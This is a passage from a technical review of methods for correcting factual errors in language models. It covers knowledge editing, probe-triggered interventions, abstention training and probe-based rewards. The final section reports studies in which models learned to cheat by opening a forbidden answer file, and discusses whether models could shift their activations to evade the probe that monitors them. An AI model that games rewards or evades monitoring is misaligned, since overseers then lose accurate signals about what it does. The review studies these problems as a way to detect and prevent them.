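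Despite the study's findings, tracing still has some value for editing. It drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average. Hase and colleagues point out that nobody had tested this choice of token fact by fact. Their experiments covered only short factual prompts and models with up to 6 billion parameters. They also began with facts the model knew, though correcting a stored error is much the same operation, with a true answer replacing a false one.

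### Choosing layers by reading the answer

One reply to this result is that tracing locates the old answer, while an editor needs to know where to install the new one. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, where they compare the old and new answers at every layer. Their "contrast-based probe" is the logit lens, which Billa used to predict where steering would work, rather than a trained classifier.

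On 10,000 prompts in LLaMA-7B, the old answer rose in the lens's ranking at the end of the subject's name in the low layers, while the new answer barely moved. In the middle layers, both rose at the last token of the prompt. In the higher layers, the old answer's probability rose and the new answer's fell. Shi and colleagues concluded that an editor should change both the low and high layers, and built JEEP to do this.

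After 10,000 edits to LLaMA-7B, JEEP scored 85.9 on a version of CounterFact, compared with 84.1 for MEMIT. The score combines success on the edited prompts, reworded prompts and unrelated facts. On real question-answer pairs, JEEP scored 72.3 and MEMIT 70.4. The gains on GPT-J were below one point. Editing only the low layers gave 84.1, the same as MEMIT, and editing only the high layers gave 66.3. Adding the high layers therefore helps a little, but Shi and colleagues removed each group of layers in turn without trying other layers in its place, so we can't tell from these comparisons whether the lens found the right ones.

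A newer method also uses the lens to choose layers, but changes activations instead of weights. In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) studied prompts that include a retrieved text whose answer conflicts with what the model has learned. In one example, the text gives 1980 as the start of a British housing scheme, but the model answers 1979. In 282 of 500 such conflicts, the right answer ranked first at some layer but not in the output. This happened far more often than Billa found on prompts that Gemma answered wrongly, probably because these prompts contained the answer.

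CoRect estimates which token is correct by comparing the lens's readings with and without the retrieved text. It then finds the feed-forward layers whose outputs lower that token's logit and cancels their effect. Ma and colleagues report that these layers include over 70% of the critical layers that ROME identifies. This overlap is weak support for choosing these layers, since about half of all layers would meet the criterion by chance if their contributions had random signs. Hase and colleagues' results also give little reason to think that the layers tracing identifies are good ones to edit. CoRect can't replace a weight edit when the prompt contains no evidence.

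### Attention heads chosen by linear probes

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested linear probes directly by repeating the inference-time intervention setup on Alpaca-7B and TruthfulQA. They used probes to select the 16 of 1,024 attention heads that best separated truthful from untruthful answers. Steering the model by adding mean differences worked much better at these heads than at 16 random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). By the usual standards, this result meant the probes had found where the model represents truthfulness.

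But the mean difference may be a poor intervention for heads where the two classes barely differ. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained a rank-one change to the matrix W that carries the heads' outputs o into the residual stream, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. The edited layer adds

(a·o)Wb

to its usual output, where a and b are learned vectors. The edit is a form of steering that adjusts its own strength: Wb is the direction, and a·o determines how far to push. To restrict an edit to certain heads, the researchers set b to zero for all the others.

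With these edits, the heads selected by probes did about as well as fine-tuning all the heads, and so did many of the random sets. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five were as effective as the full set, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The probe-selected heads had only a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model compares given answers instead of writing its own.

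Setting parts of b to zero restricts where the edit writes, but a can still read every head in the same layer, so an edit to a random head could use information from a head with a better probe. This weakens the comparison somewhat, but the experiment still shows that a probe's accuracy at a location is a poor guide to whether an edit there can work. Probes mattered for mean-difference steering, the cruder method, but made little difference once training could find a good edit. The task was truthfulness in general, so the result may not apply to choosing a layer for a specific fact, such as a birth year.

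### Correcting real errors

CounterFact tests whether an editor can make a model wrong in a particular way. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether editors can make it right. They collected 19,249 questions from three standard datasets, kept those that a model answered wrongly, and wrote in the right answers, starting from the original model each time. For Llama-2-7b-chat, which failed on 12,715 questions, the success rates in percent were:

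| Method | Usual test | Realistic test | Realistic test, reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning) | 100.0 | 61.1 | 56.0 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 41.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 45.0 |
| MEND (a trained network predicts the edit) | 94.2 | 33.3 | 32.8 |
| WISE (added memory) | 99.8 | 21.6 | 12.2 |
| GRACE (added memory) | 98.3 | 1.2 | 8.7 |

Editing methods averaged 38.5% on the realistic test, compared with about 96% on the usual one. Much of the difference arises because the usual test feeds the model the correct earlier tokens before scoring each new one, so one mistake can't lead to another. If a model gets each of four tokens right 90% of the time under these conditions, it scores 90%, but it would write the whole answer correctly only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. The usual test also cuts the output to the length of the right answer. This hides the main failure of WISE and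 GRACE, whose edited models often gave the right answer and then added something false.

Even in realistic tests, ROME edits corrected more than half of the model's real errors, which is better than any steering result on ordinary fact questions. Roy and colleagues' steering corrected none on trivia. The comparison is unfair, though, because only ROME is given the right answer.

Locating the fact also gave no consistent advantage over fine-tuning. FT-M, a fine-tuning method, scored slightly higher than ROME on Llama-2 and Mistral-7B (56.2% against 55.5%), but much lower on Llama-3-8B (56.0% against 69.1%).

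### Damage from successive edits

An operator who corrects errors as users report them has to edit the same weights repeatedly. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate on the realistic test fell to about 10%.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, identify two causes of model degradation. The first is overfitting. Llama-3-8B assigned an average probability of 0.49 to facts it had learned in ordinary training, but 0.75 to 0.99 to edited facts, depending on the method. The second is growth of the edited matrices. After 10,000 edits to the same model, their size (norm) had about doubled with AlphaEdit and grown more than tenfold with MEMIT. Larger matrices produce larger outputs, so the edited layers increasingly outweigh the rest of the network. This fits Hase and colleagues'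 idea that edits override other layers, and suggests that this overriding eventually damages the model.

To limit overfitting, Gupta and colleagues stop the search for v* as soon as the new answer becomes the most likely one. After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, Llama-3-8B had these scores on CounterFact, in percent:

| Method | Edited prompts | Reworded prompts | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
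| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| AlphaEdit with early stopping | 88.4 | 82.1 | 56.5 |

Each score is the share of cases in which the model prefers the intended answer to one alternative, so a model that assigned probabilities at random would score about 50%. By this standard, MEMIT had destroyed both the new facts and the related old ones. Early stopping preserved most of AlphaEdit's new facts, but its score on similar subjects was still far below the 89.5% that Suresh and Hariharan measured before any edits. Gupta and colleagues report that their full method, ENCORE, which also limits the growth of the matrices, allows 10,000 edits without loss on six tests of general ability.

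Suresh and Hariharan also tested AlphaEdit up to 10,000 edits. In all four of their models, success on edited prompts was above 97% after 2,000 edits but between 48% and 50% after 5,000. By 10,000 edits, it had risen to 69% in Llama-3-8B and 98% in GPT-J. They leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real. The measurement at 5,000 edits looks more doubtful, because four models fell to nearly the same score and Llama-3-8B's 69% at 10,000 edits is close to Gupta and colleagues' 72.7%.

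The damage to Llama-3-8B's other abilities is clearer. Its score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Most of the decline came after about 5,000 edits. Its ability to refuse unsafe requests while answering harmless ones also dropped sharply around that point.

AlphaEdit worked on some newer models but not on others. After 2,000 edits, success on edited prompts was 99.8% for Qwen2.5-3B and 45.3% for Gemma-2-2B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma's extra normalization step after each feed-forward layer rescales the edit, whereas AlphaEdit relies on the layer's output entering the residual stream unchanged. Phi-3 also scored near 50%, but its scores were close to random before editing too. That suggests a fault in the test setup, so the Phi-3 result is weak evidence about the editing method.

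## Using probe readings to trigger and reward corrections

A probe can help correct errors even if steering along its direction doesn't fix them and its score contains no information about the right answer. The operator can use the score to decide when to intervene and leave the correction to something else, such as a second attempt by the model, a search engine, or training that teaches the model to revise its own claims.

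### When a trigger pays off

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 400 are wrong, and an intervention corrects 15% of wrong answers but breaks 12% of right ones. If the operator applies it to every answer, it corrects 60 and breaks 72, a net loss of 12. Now suppose the operator applies it only to answers that a probe flags, and the probe flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It then corrects 48 of the 320 wrong answers it reaches and breaks about 14 of the 120 right ones, a net gain of about 34, which raises accuracy from 60% to 63.4%.

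More generally, let e be the share of answers that are wrong, r the share of wrong answers that the probe flags, and f the share of right answers that it flags. If the intervention corrects a share c of the wrong answers it reaches and breaks a share d of the right ones, the net gain per answer is

G = e·r·c − (1 − e)·f·d

This is positive when r/f is greater than (1 − e)d/(ec). In the example, r/f is 4 and only has to exceed 1.2. A more accurate model needs a better detector. If only 5% of the answers were wrong, r/f would have to exceed 15.2, and the same probe and intervention would cause a net loss of about 17 correct answers per 1,000.

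A trigger can reduce the damage the intervention does, but it doesn't help it correct more errors. Even with a perfect detector, the intervention would correct only 60 of the 400 wrong answers.

The calculation also assumes that the intervention works equally well on flagged and unflagged answers, which is probably too optimistic. Correctness probes mostly flag guesses, and when a model is guessing, it often doesn't know the right answer. The right answers they flag are probably ones the model was unsure of, which are easier to break. If the intervention corrected only 10% of the flagged wrong answers and broke 25% of the flagged right ones, it would correct 32 and break 30. That would resemble Liu's probe-triggered steering on medical questions, which gave no reliable gain.

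### Another attempt by the model

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, compared three triggered interventions on arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding two numbers instead of multiplying them, and let the model continue from there. In all five model variants, a linear probe distinguished altered from unaltered solutions with an AUROC above 0.98. When the probe fired, the researchers did one of the following:

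- Reprompting adds an instruction to recheck the work.
- Regenerating makes the model write the previous step again and continue from the new result.
- Branching samples four versions of the next step and keeps the one with the lowest probe score.

On 65 altered problems, Qwen2.5-3B had these results, added up over the five types of error that the researchers inserted:

| Intervention | Corrected | Broken | Net gain |
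|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regenerating | 21 | 16 | +5 |
| Branching | 4 | 1 | +3 |

Neither gain is clearly different from chance. In McNemar's test, the gain from regenerating is 0.8 standard deviations from zero and the gain from branching is 1.3. In Llama-3.1-8B, branching corrected four answers and broke none, which would happen one time in sixteen if each change were equally likely to correct or break an answer. Goel and colleagues favor branching because it breaks so few answers, but they estimate that it makes inference take about ten times as much compute.

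Regenerating worked better for some types of error than others. It corrected seven answers and broke one when the inserted error was a wrong unit, but corrected two and broke four when the error was a percentage taken the wrong way round. Each type had only 9 to 16 problems. The researchers suggest choosing the intervention according to the type of error, which would require a classifier for error types.

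The probe's near-perfect score was of little use for triggering corrections because the probe fired on 96–100% of the altered problems, whether or not the model went on to recover from the error. When Goel and colleagues used it to predict which of these errors would spoil the final answer, the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, about chance. This means r and f were about equal for the final answer, so the trigger barely separated the errors that spoiled the answer from those that didn't. Most wrong answers must also have had other causes, since the models solved only 23–31% of the problems even without an inserted error.

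Some of the signal may have come directly from the text. A probe on the average of all token vectors reached an AUROC of about 0.91 at layer 0, before the model had computed anything. However, a probe trained on four of the five types of inserted error also detected the remaining type, with an AUROC of at least 0.916, so it didn't just learn to recognize each type separately.

A much less accurate probe can be more useful if its labels reflect the consequences of a choice. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied points in mathematical solutions where a model could plausibly continue with any of several tokens. They appended each candidate token with a probability of at least 1%, sampled 128 continuations from it and recorded the share that reached the right answer. A candidate's value is its share minus the average for the candidates at the same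 point. If three candidates lead to the right answer in 50%, 40% and 30% of continuations, their values are +10, 0 and −10 points. Subtracting the average removes the effect of problem difficulty, which inflates the scores of many correctness probes.

In Qwen3-1.7B, the best probe read four components of one feed-forward layer's output. On pairs of candidates with clearly different values, its AUROC was only 0.587, but the model's own token probabilities scored lower, at 0.509. The researchers then used a similar probe to choose the next token at up to 64 uncertain points in each solution. On 100 problems left out of the probe's training, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 54.5%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.6 to 8.3 points.

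Part of this gain may not be due to the probe. Choosing at random among the same candidates gave 51.8% accuracy, 2.7 points below choosing with the probe, and a test of this size probably can't distinguish that difference from zero. The model also has to propose a good token before the probe can choose it, as in Orgad and colleagues' experiment with whole answers.

### Re-ranking the next word in medical answers

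The clearest results for a triggered correction come from a medical model. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security team at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a trigger for AntAngelMed, which has 100 billion parameters. At every token, a small network reads the model's activations and produces four scores:

- Eligibility indicates whether the text is making a medical claim with serious consequences.
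- Global risk indicates whether the response as a whole is moving toward a harmful conclusion.
- Future risk indicates whether a medical error is likely within the next 32 tokens.
- Error boundary indicates whether an error has just become identifiable.

The intervention starts only if eligibility is above its threshold. Global risk must also be high, or be moderate while one of the last two scores is high.

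The intervention itself acts on the logits of the next token, so it is neither steering nor a weight edit. The researchers fine-tuned a second version of the model on dangerous medical answers, such as wrong doses and drugs that are unsafe for a particular patient. When the trigger fires, both versions process the same text. The system takes the original model's 50 most likely tokens and gives each token v a new logit:

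z′(v) = (1 + α)·z(v) − α·z_risk(v)

Here z is the original model's logit, z_risk is the logit from the version trained on dangerous answers, and α is 2. Suppose the right dose is 5 mg. The original model gives "50" a logit of 2.2 and "5" a logit of 2.0, while the risk-trained version gives them 3.0 and 1.0. The new logits are 0.6 for "50" and 4.0 for "5", so the right dose is now more likely than the wrong one. The risk-trained version shows what typical errors look like, but the alternatives have to come from the original model's candidates.

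Of the erroneous responses, 12.58% became safe and 12.45% became uncertain. Of the initially safe responses, 1.84% became erroneous or uncertain. Among responses where the intervention ran, it made 15.22% of the erroneous ones safe and 6.78% of the safe ones erroneous or uncertain. If responses changed only when the trigger fired, it must have fired on about 83% of the erroneous responses and 27% of the safe ones.

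These rates are close to those in the opening example. With 400 erroneous responses in 1,000, the method would repair about 50 and damage 11, a net gain of 39. If the intervention worked as well on the responses that the trigger skipped, intervening on every response would repair 61 and damage 41, a net gain of 20. The triggered method damages more responses than it repairs when fewer than about 13% of responses contain an error.

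Some of the repairs may be due to chance, because any change in how a model chooses tokens will turn some wrong answers into right ones. Comparing the method with an equally large random change to the logits would help test this. The operator must also anticipate which kinds of error will occur, since the risk-trained version covers only five categories.

The trigger protects the model's other abilities. When the researchers re-ranked tokens throughout every response, scores fell on five of six general benchmarks. The competition mathematics score, for example, fell from 66.7 to 60.0, but it stayed at 66.7 with the trigger because the intervention never ran on those problems. The trigger also saves time. Running both versions throughout raised the average response time from 37 to 61 seconds, compared with an estimated 39 seconds for a triggered intervention of at most 64 tokens. That shorter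 intervention made 11.72% of the erroneous responses safe, almost as many as the full intervention.

### Declining to answer or looking up the fact

If a model never learned a fact, trying again or reranking its candidate answers is unlikely to produce the right one. The system can instead search for the fact or decline to answer.

If a system withholds every answer flagged by the probe from the opening example, it withholds 320 wrong answers and 120 right ones. Of the 560 answers that remain, 480 are right, so accuracy rises from 60% to about 86%, but the number of right answers falls from 600 to 480. This is worthwhile if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than 0.375 (120/320) times as much as giving a right one, a condition that is easy to meet in medicine. However, withholding a wrong answer doesn't correct it, since the user still doesn't get the right one.

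A model can also learn to decline, without a probe running alongside it. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, describe a way to train the effect of steering into the weights. They sample ten answers to each question and label the question "known" if at least seven are right and "unknown" if at least seven are wrong. At one layer, they record the activation a at the last token of each question and compute the difference between the class means, v = μ_unknown − μ_known. They then set a target for each activation:

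t = a + αv for unknown questions
t = a − αv for known questions

Finally, they train weights in that layer to move its output toward these targets by minimizing the average squared distance. For a one-dimensional example, suppose α = 0.5 and the class means are −2 for unknown questions and 2 for known ones, so v = −4. An unknown question at −1 gets the target −3, and a known question at 1 gets the target 3. Training moves the two groups apart, which makes the model more likely to decline unknown questions and answer known ones.

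CASAL reduced the rate at which the model attempted unknown questions by about 30–40% on several sets of short factual questions. With 640 training examples, it matched or beat three standard training methods that used 12,800. Steering along a fixed direction suits this task because the desired response is the same for every unknown question, whereas the correct birth year varies from person to person.

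The effect on known questions was mixed. The table gives the share of known questions that the model declined and its accuracy on them, in percent:

| Dataset | Declined before | Declined after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 18.2 | 19.9 | 91.1 | 85.1 |
| TriviaQA | 7.9 | 7.3 | 95.8 | 95.3 |
| EntityQA | 8.9 | 6.8 | 88.6 | 89.9 |

The paper claims that CASAL doesn't harm performance on known questions, but accuracy on PopQA fell by six points. The MMLU score stayed at 68.0.

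The labels also mark every question the model usually gets wrong as unknown, whatever the reason for the errors. The trained layer has no basis for distinguishing a stored error from a known fact, so the model will probably keep giving the wrong answer. If the model has the right answer but rarely expresses it, CASAL may teach it to decline a question it could have answered after some intermediate reasoning.

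Searching for the answer can supply a missing fact, but every search takes time and may return misleading text. A probe could limit searches to questions the model is likely to get wrong. With the probe from the opening example, the system would search for 440 answers instead of 1,000. If the retrieved text corrected 70% of the flagged wrong answers and misled the model on 5% of the flagged right ones, the system would gain 218 correct answers overall. It wouldn't matter much whether the probe detected what this model had learned or only which questions are hard, because hard questions are good candidates for a search.

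A search could also correct stored errors, since the information comes from outside the model. But correctness probes miss most stored errors, so they would rarely trigger a search for them. The model also has to use what the search returns, which it often failed to do in the conflicts Ma and colleagues studied.

### Training a model to correct itself

Probe scores can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making outputs with high rewards more likely. This requires a score for every output, and having a larger model check every claim in a long answer takes a lot of computation. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting neural networks, used probes to replace most of this checking in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026). They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to revise false claims in long answers about subjects such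 as biology, law and history.

Their method uses four probes:

- The localization probe finds the parts of an answer that make a checkable claim.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
- The retraction probe estimates the probability that a retraction properly withdraws a false claim.
- The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction identifies the error and replaces it with a true claim.

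All four probes use a small attention mechanism to combine activations from several tokens, so they are more complex than linear probes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, labeled their training data. It picked out the claims in sample answers, checked them with web search, and graded sample retractions and corrections. The probes learned to predict these labels. Goodfire explains that most of the time and expense of fact-checking therefore goes into training the probes, which are then quick and cheap to run. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, whereas the researchers estimate that using Gemini for every reward would have cost about $344,064.

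When the classification probe flags a claim, the system asks the model in a separate prompt whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and the model writes a revision to match. The reward for a retraction or correction is the product of three scores: how legible the revision is, whether it stays on topic, and how highly the relevant probe rates it. An illegible revision earns little, even if the probe gives it a high score. The original Gemma model judges legibility and relevance. The reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the revision, not from the model in training. The researchers set a target of 60 corrections for every 40 retractions so that the model wouldn't learn to retract everything, which is easier.

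After training, the full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, according to Gemini. For each flagged claim, the system sampled 32 revisions, chose between retracting and correcting by majority vote, and used the revision with the highest probe score. For every 100 false claims by the original model, the 58 that disappeared break down as follows:

| Source of the reduction | False claims removed |
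|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Earlier revisions in the answer make later claims more accurate | 35 |
| Revisions resolve false claims directly, minus new errors | 13 |

Inserting each revision into the answer while the model is still writing it has the largest effect. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the model becomes more cautious when its own retractions and corrections are part of the text. The model also made 7% fewer claims per answer (59.1 instead of 63.6). If the omitted claims were false as often as the others, omitting them would account for about six of the 35. The rest would come from greater accuracy in the claims it did make.

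Detecting errors and prompting the model to revise them was enough for roughly half of the total effect, even without training on the rewards. With the same detection probes and its revisions inserted into its answers, the untrained model achieved a reduction similar to the 31% that the trained model achieved without inserted revisions.

Relatively few false claims became true ones. In the full system, the detection probes flagged 56% of the false claims. The model corrected 22% of those, properly retracted 36%, and handled the other 42% badly. These rates give about seven corrections and 11 retractions when applied to the 55 false claims that remain after the first two effects in the table. These add up to more than the net figure of 13, presumably because some revisions introduced new errors, so corrections account for at most about seven of the 58 points.

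We would expect this if many of the errors came from facts the model didn't know. The external grader used web search to provide labels during training, but the trained model had to write its corrections from its own knowledge. A probe can reward the model for expressing a fact it has learned or for withdrawing a guess, but the reward doesn't contain the right date or name. If the model chose corrections and retractions in the intended ratio of 60 to 40 at test time, about 37% of its corrections succeeded, compared with 90% of its retractions.

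The probes were also better than Gemma's own judgment at choosing among revisions. With 256 samples per claim, choosing by probe score resolved nearly 15 percentage points more of the errors than choosing by Gemma's 1-to-10 ratings. The researchers conclude that Gemma's activations are a better basis for ranking the revisions than its outputs. But the probes were trained on Gemini's grades, while Gemma rated the revisions without such training. These labels may account for much of the difference, as in Liu, Casper and colleagues' comparison of probes with outputs.

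Gemini graded the final results with the same prompts and tools that produced the probes' labels, so the evaluation would miss any errors that Gemini made consistently. The researchers checked samples by hand to limit this risk. The trained model's MMLU score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by at most one point. In rare cases, repeated revisions in the middle of an answer caused the rest of the text to break down.

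### Rewarding how a model reaches its answer

Goodfire has since used probes to influence how a model solves a task, Booth reported in TIME in November 2026 (*Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*). The researchers gave models math puzzles and told them not to open an accompanying file of answers. Ordinary training rewarded any right answer, and the models learned to open the file almost every time. The new method lowers the reward when a probe detects signs of cheating in the activations.

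*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives more detailed results from the same tests. The penalty nearly eliminated cheating within about ten training updates, and the models learned to solve 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. The simpler remedy of discarding solutions that involved cheating did not reliably prevent it. The penalty's effect also carried over to chess puzzles, which the models had not been trained on. On these puzzles, models trained with the penalty opened the forbidden file at most 0.4% of the time, while Booth gives 99% for a model trained without it.

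Like the rewards for revisions, this method can't teach a model a fact it never learned, such as a birth year. The models in the puzzle experiment could find the answers honestly once cheating no longer raised their reward. A penalty on guessing might likewise lead a model to use a fact it has learned but seldom expresses, or to decline to answer. Booth also notes that Goodfire has tested the method only on models about 1/300 the size of the largest current systems.

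A model trained on a probe's score may learn to change the activations the probe reads without changing the behavior the probe is supposed to detect. Prasad and colleagues reply that their reward probes read a frozen model, which the training can't alter, and that the probes chose revisions equally well when run on the trained model's activations. They add that this result might change with further training. Thomas Fel, a co-author of the November paper, told Booth that a recalibrated probe could detect a shifted pattern again, and that more sophisticated statistical tools could find some of the patterns simple probes miss.
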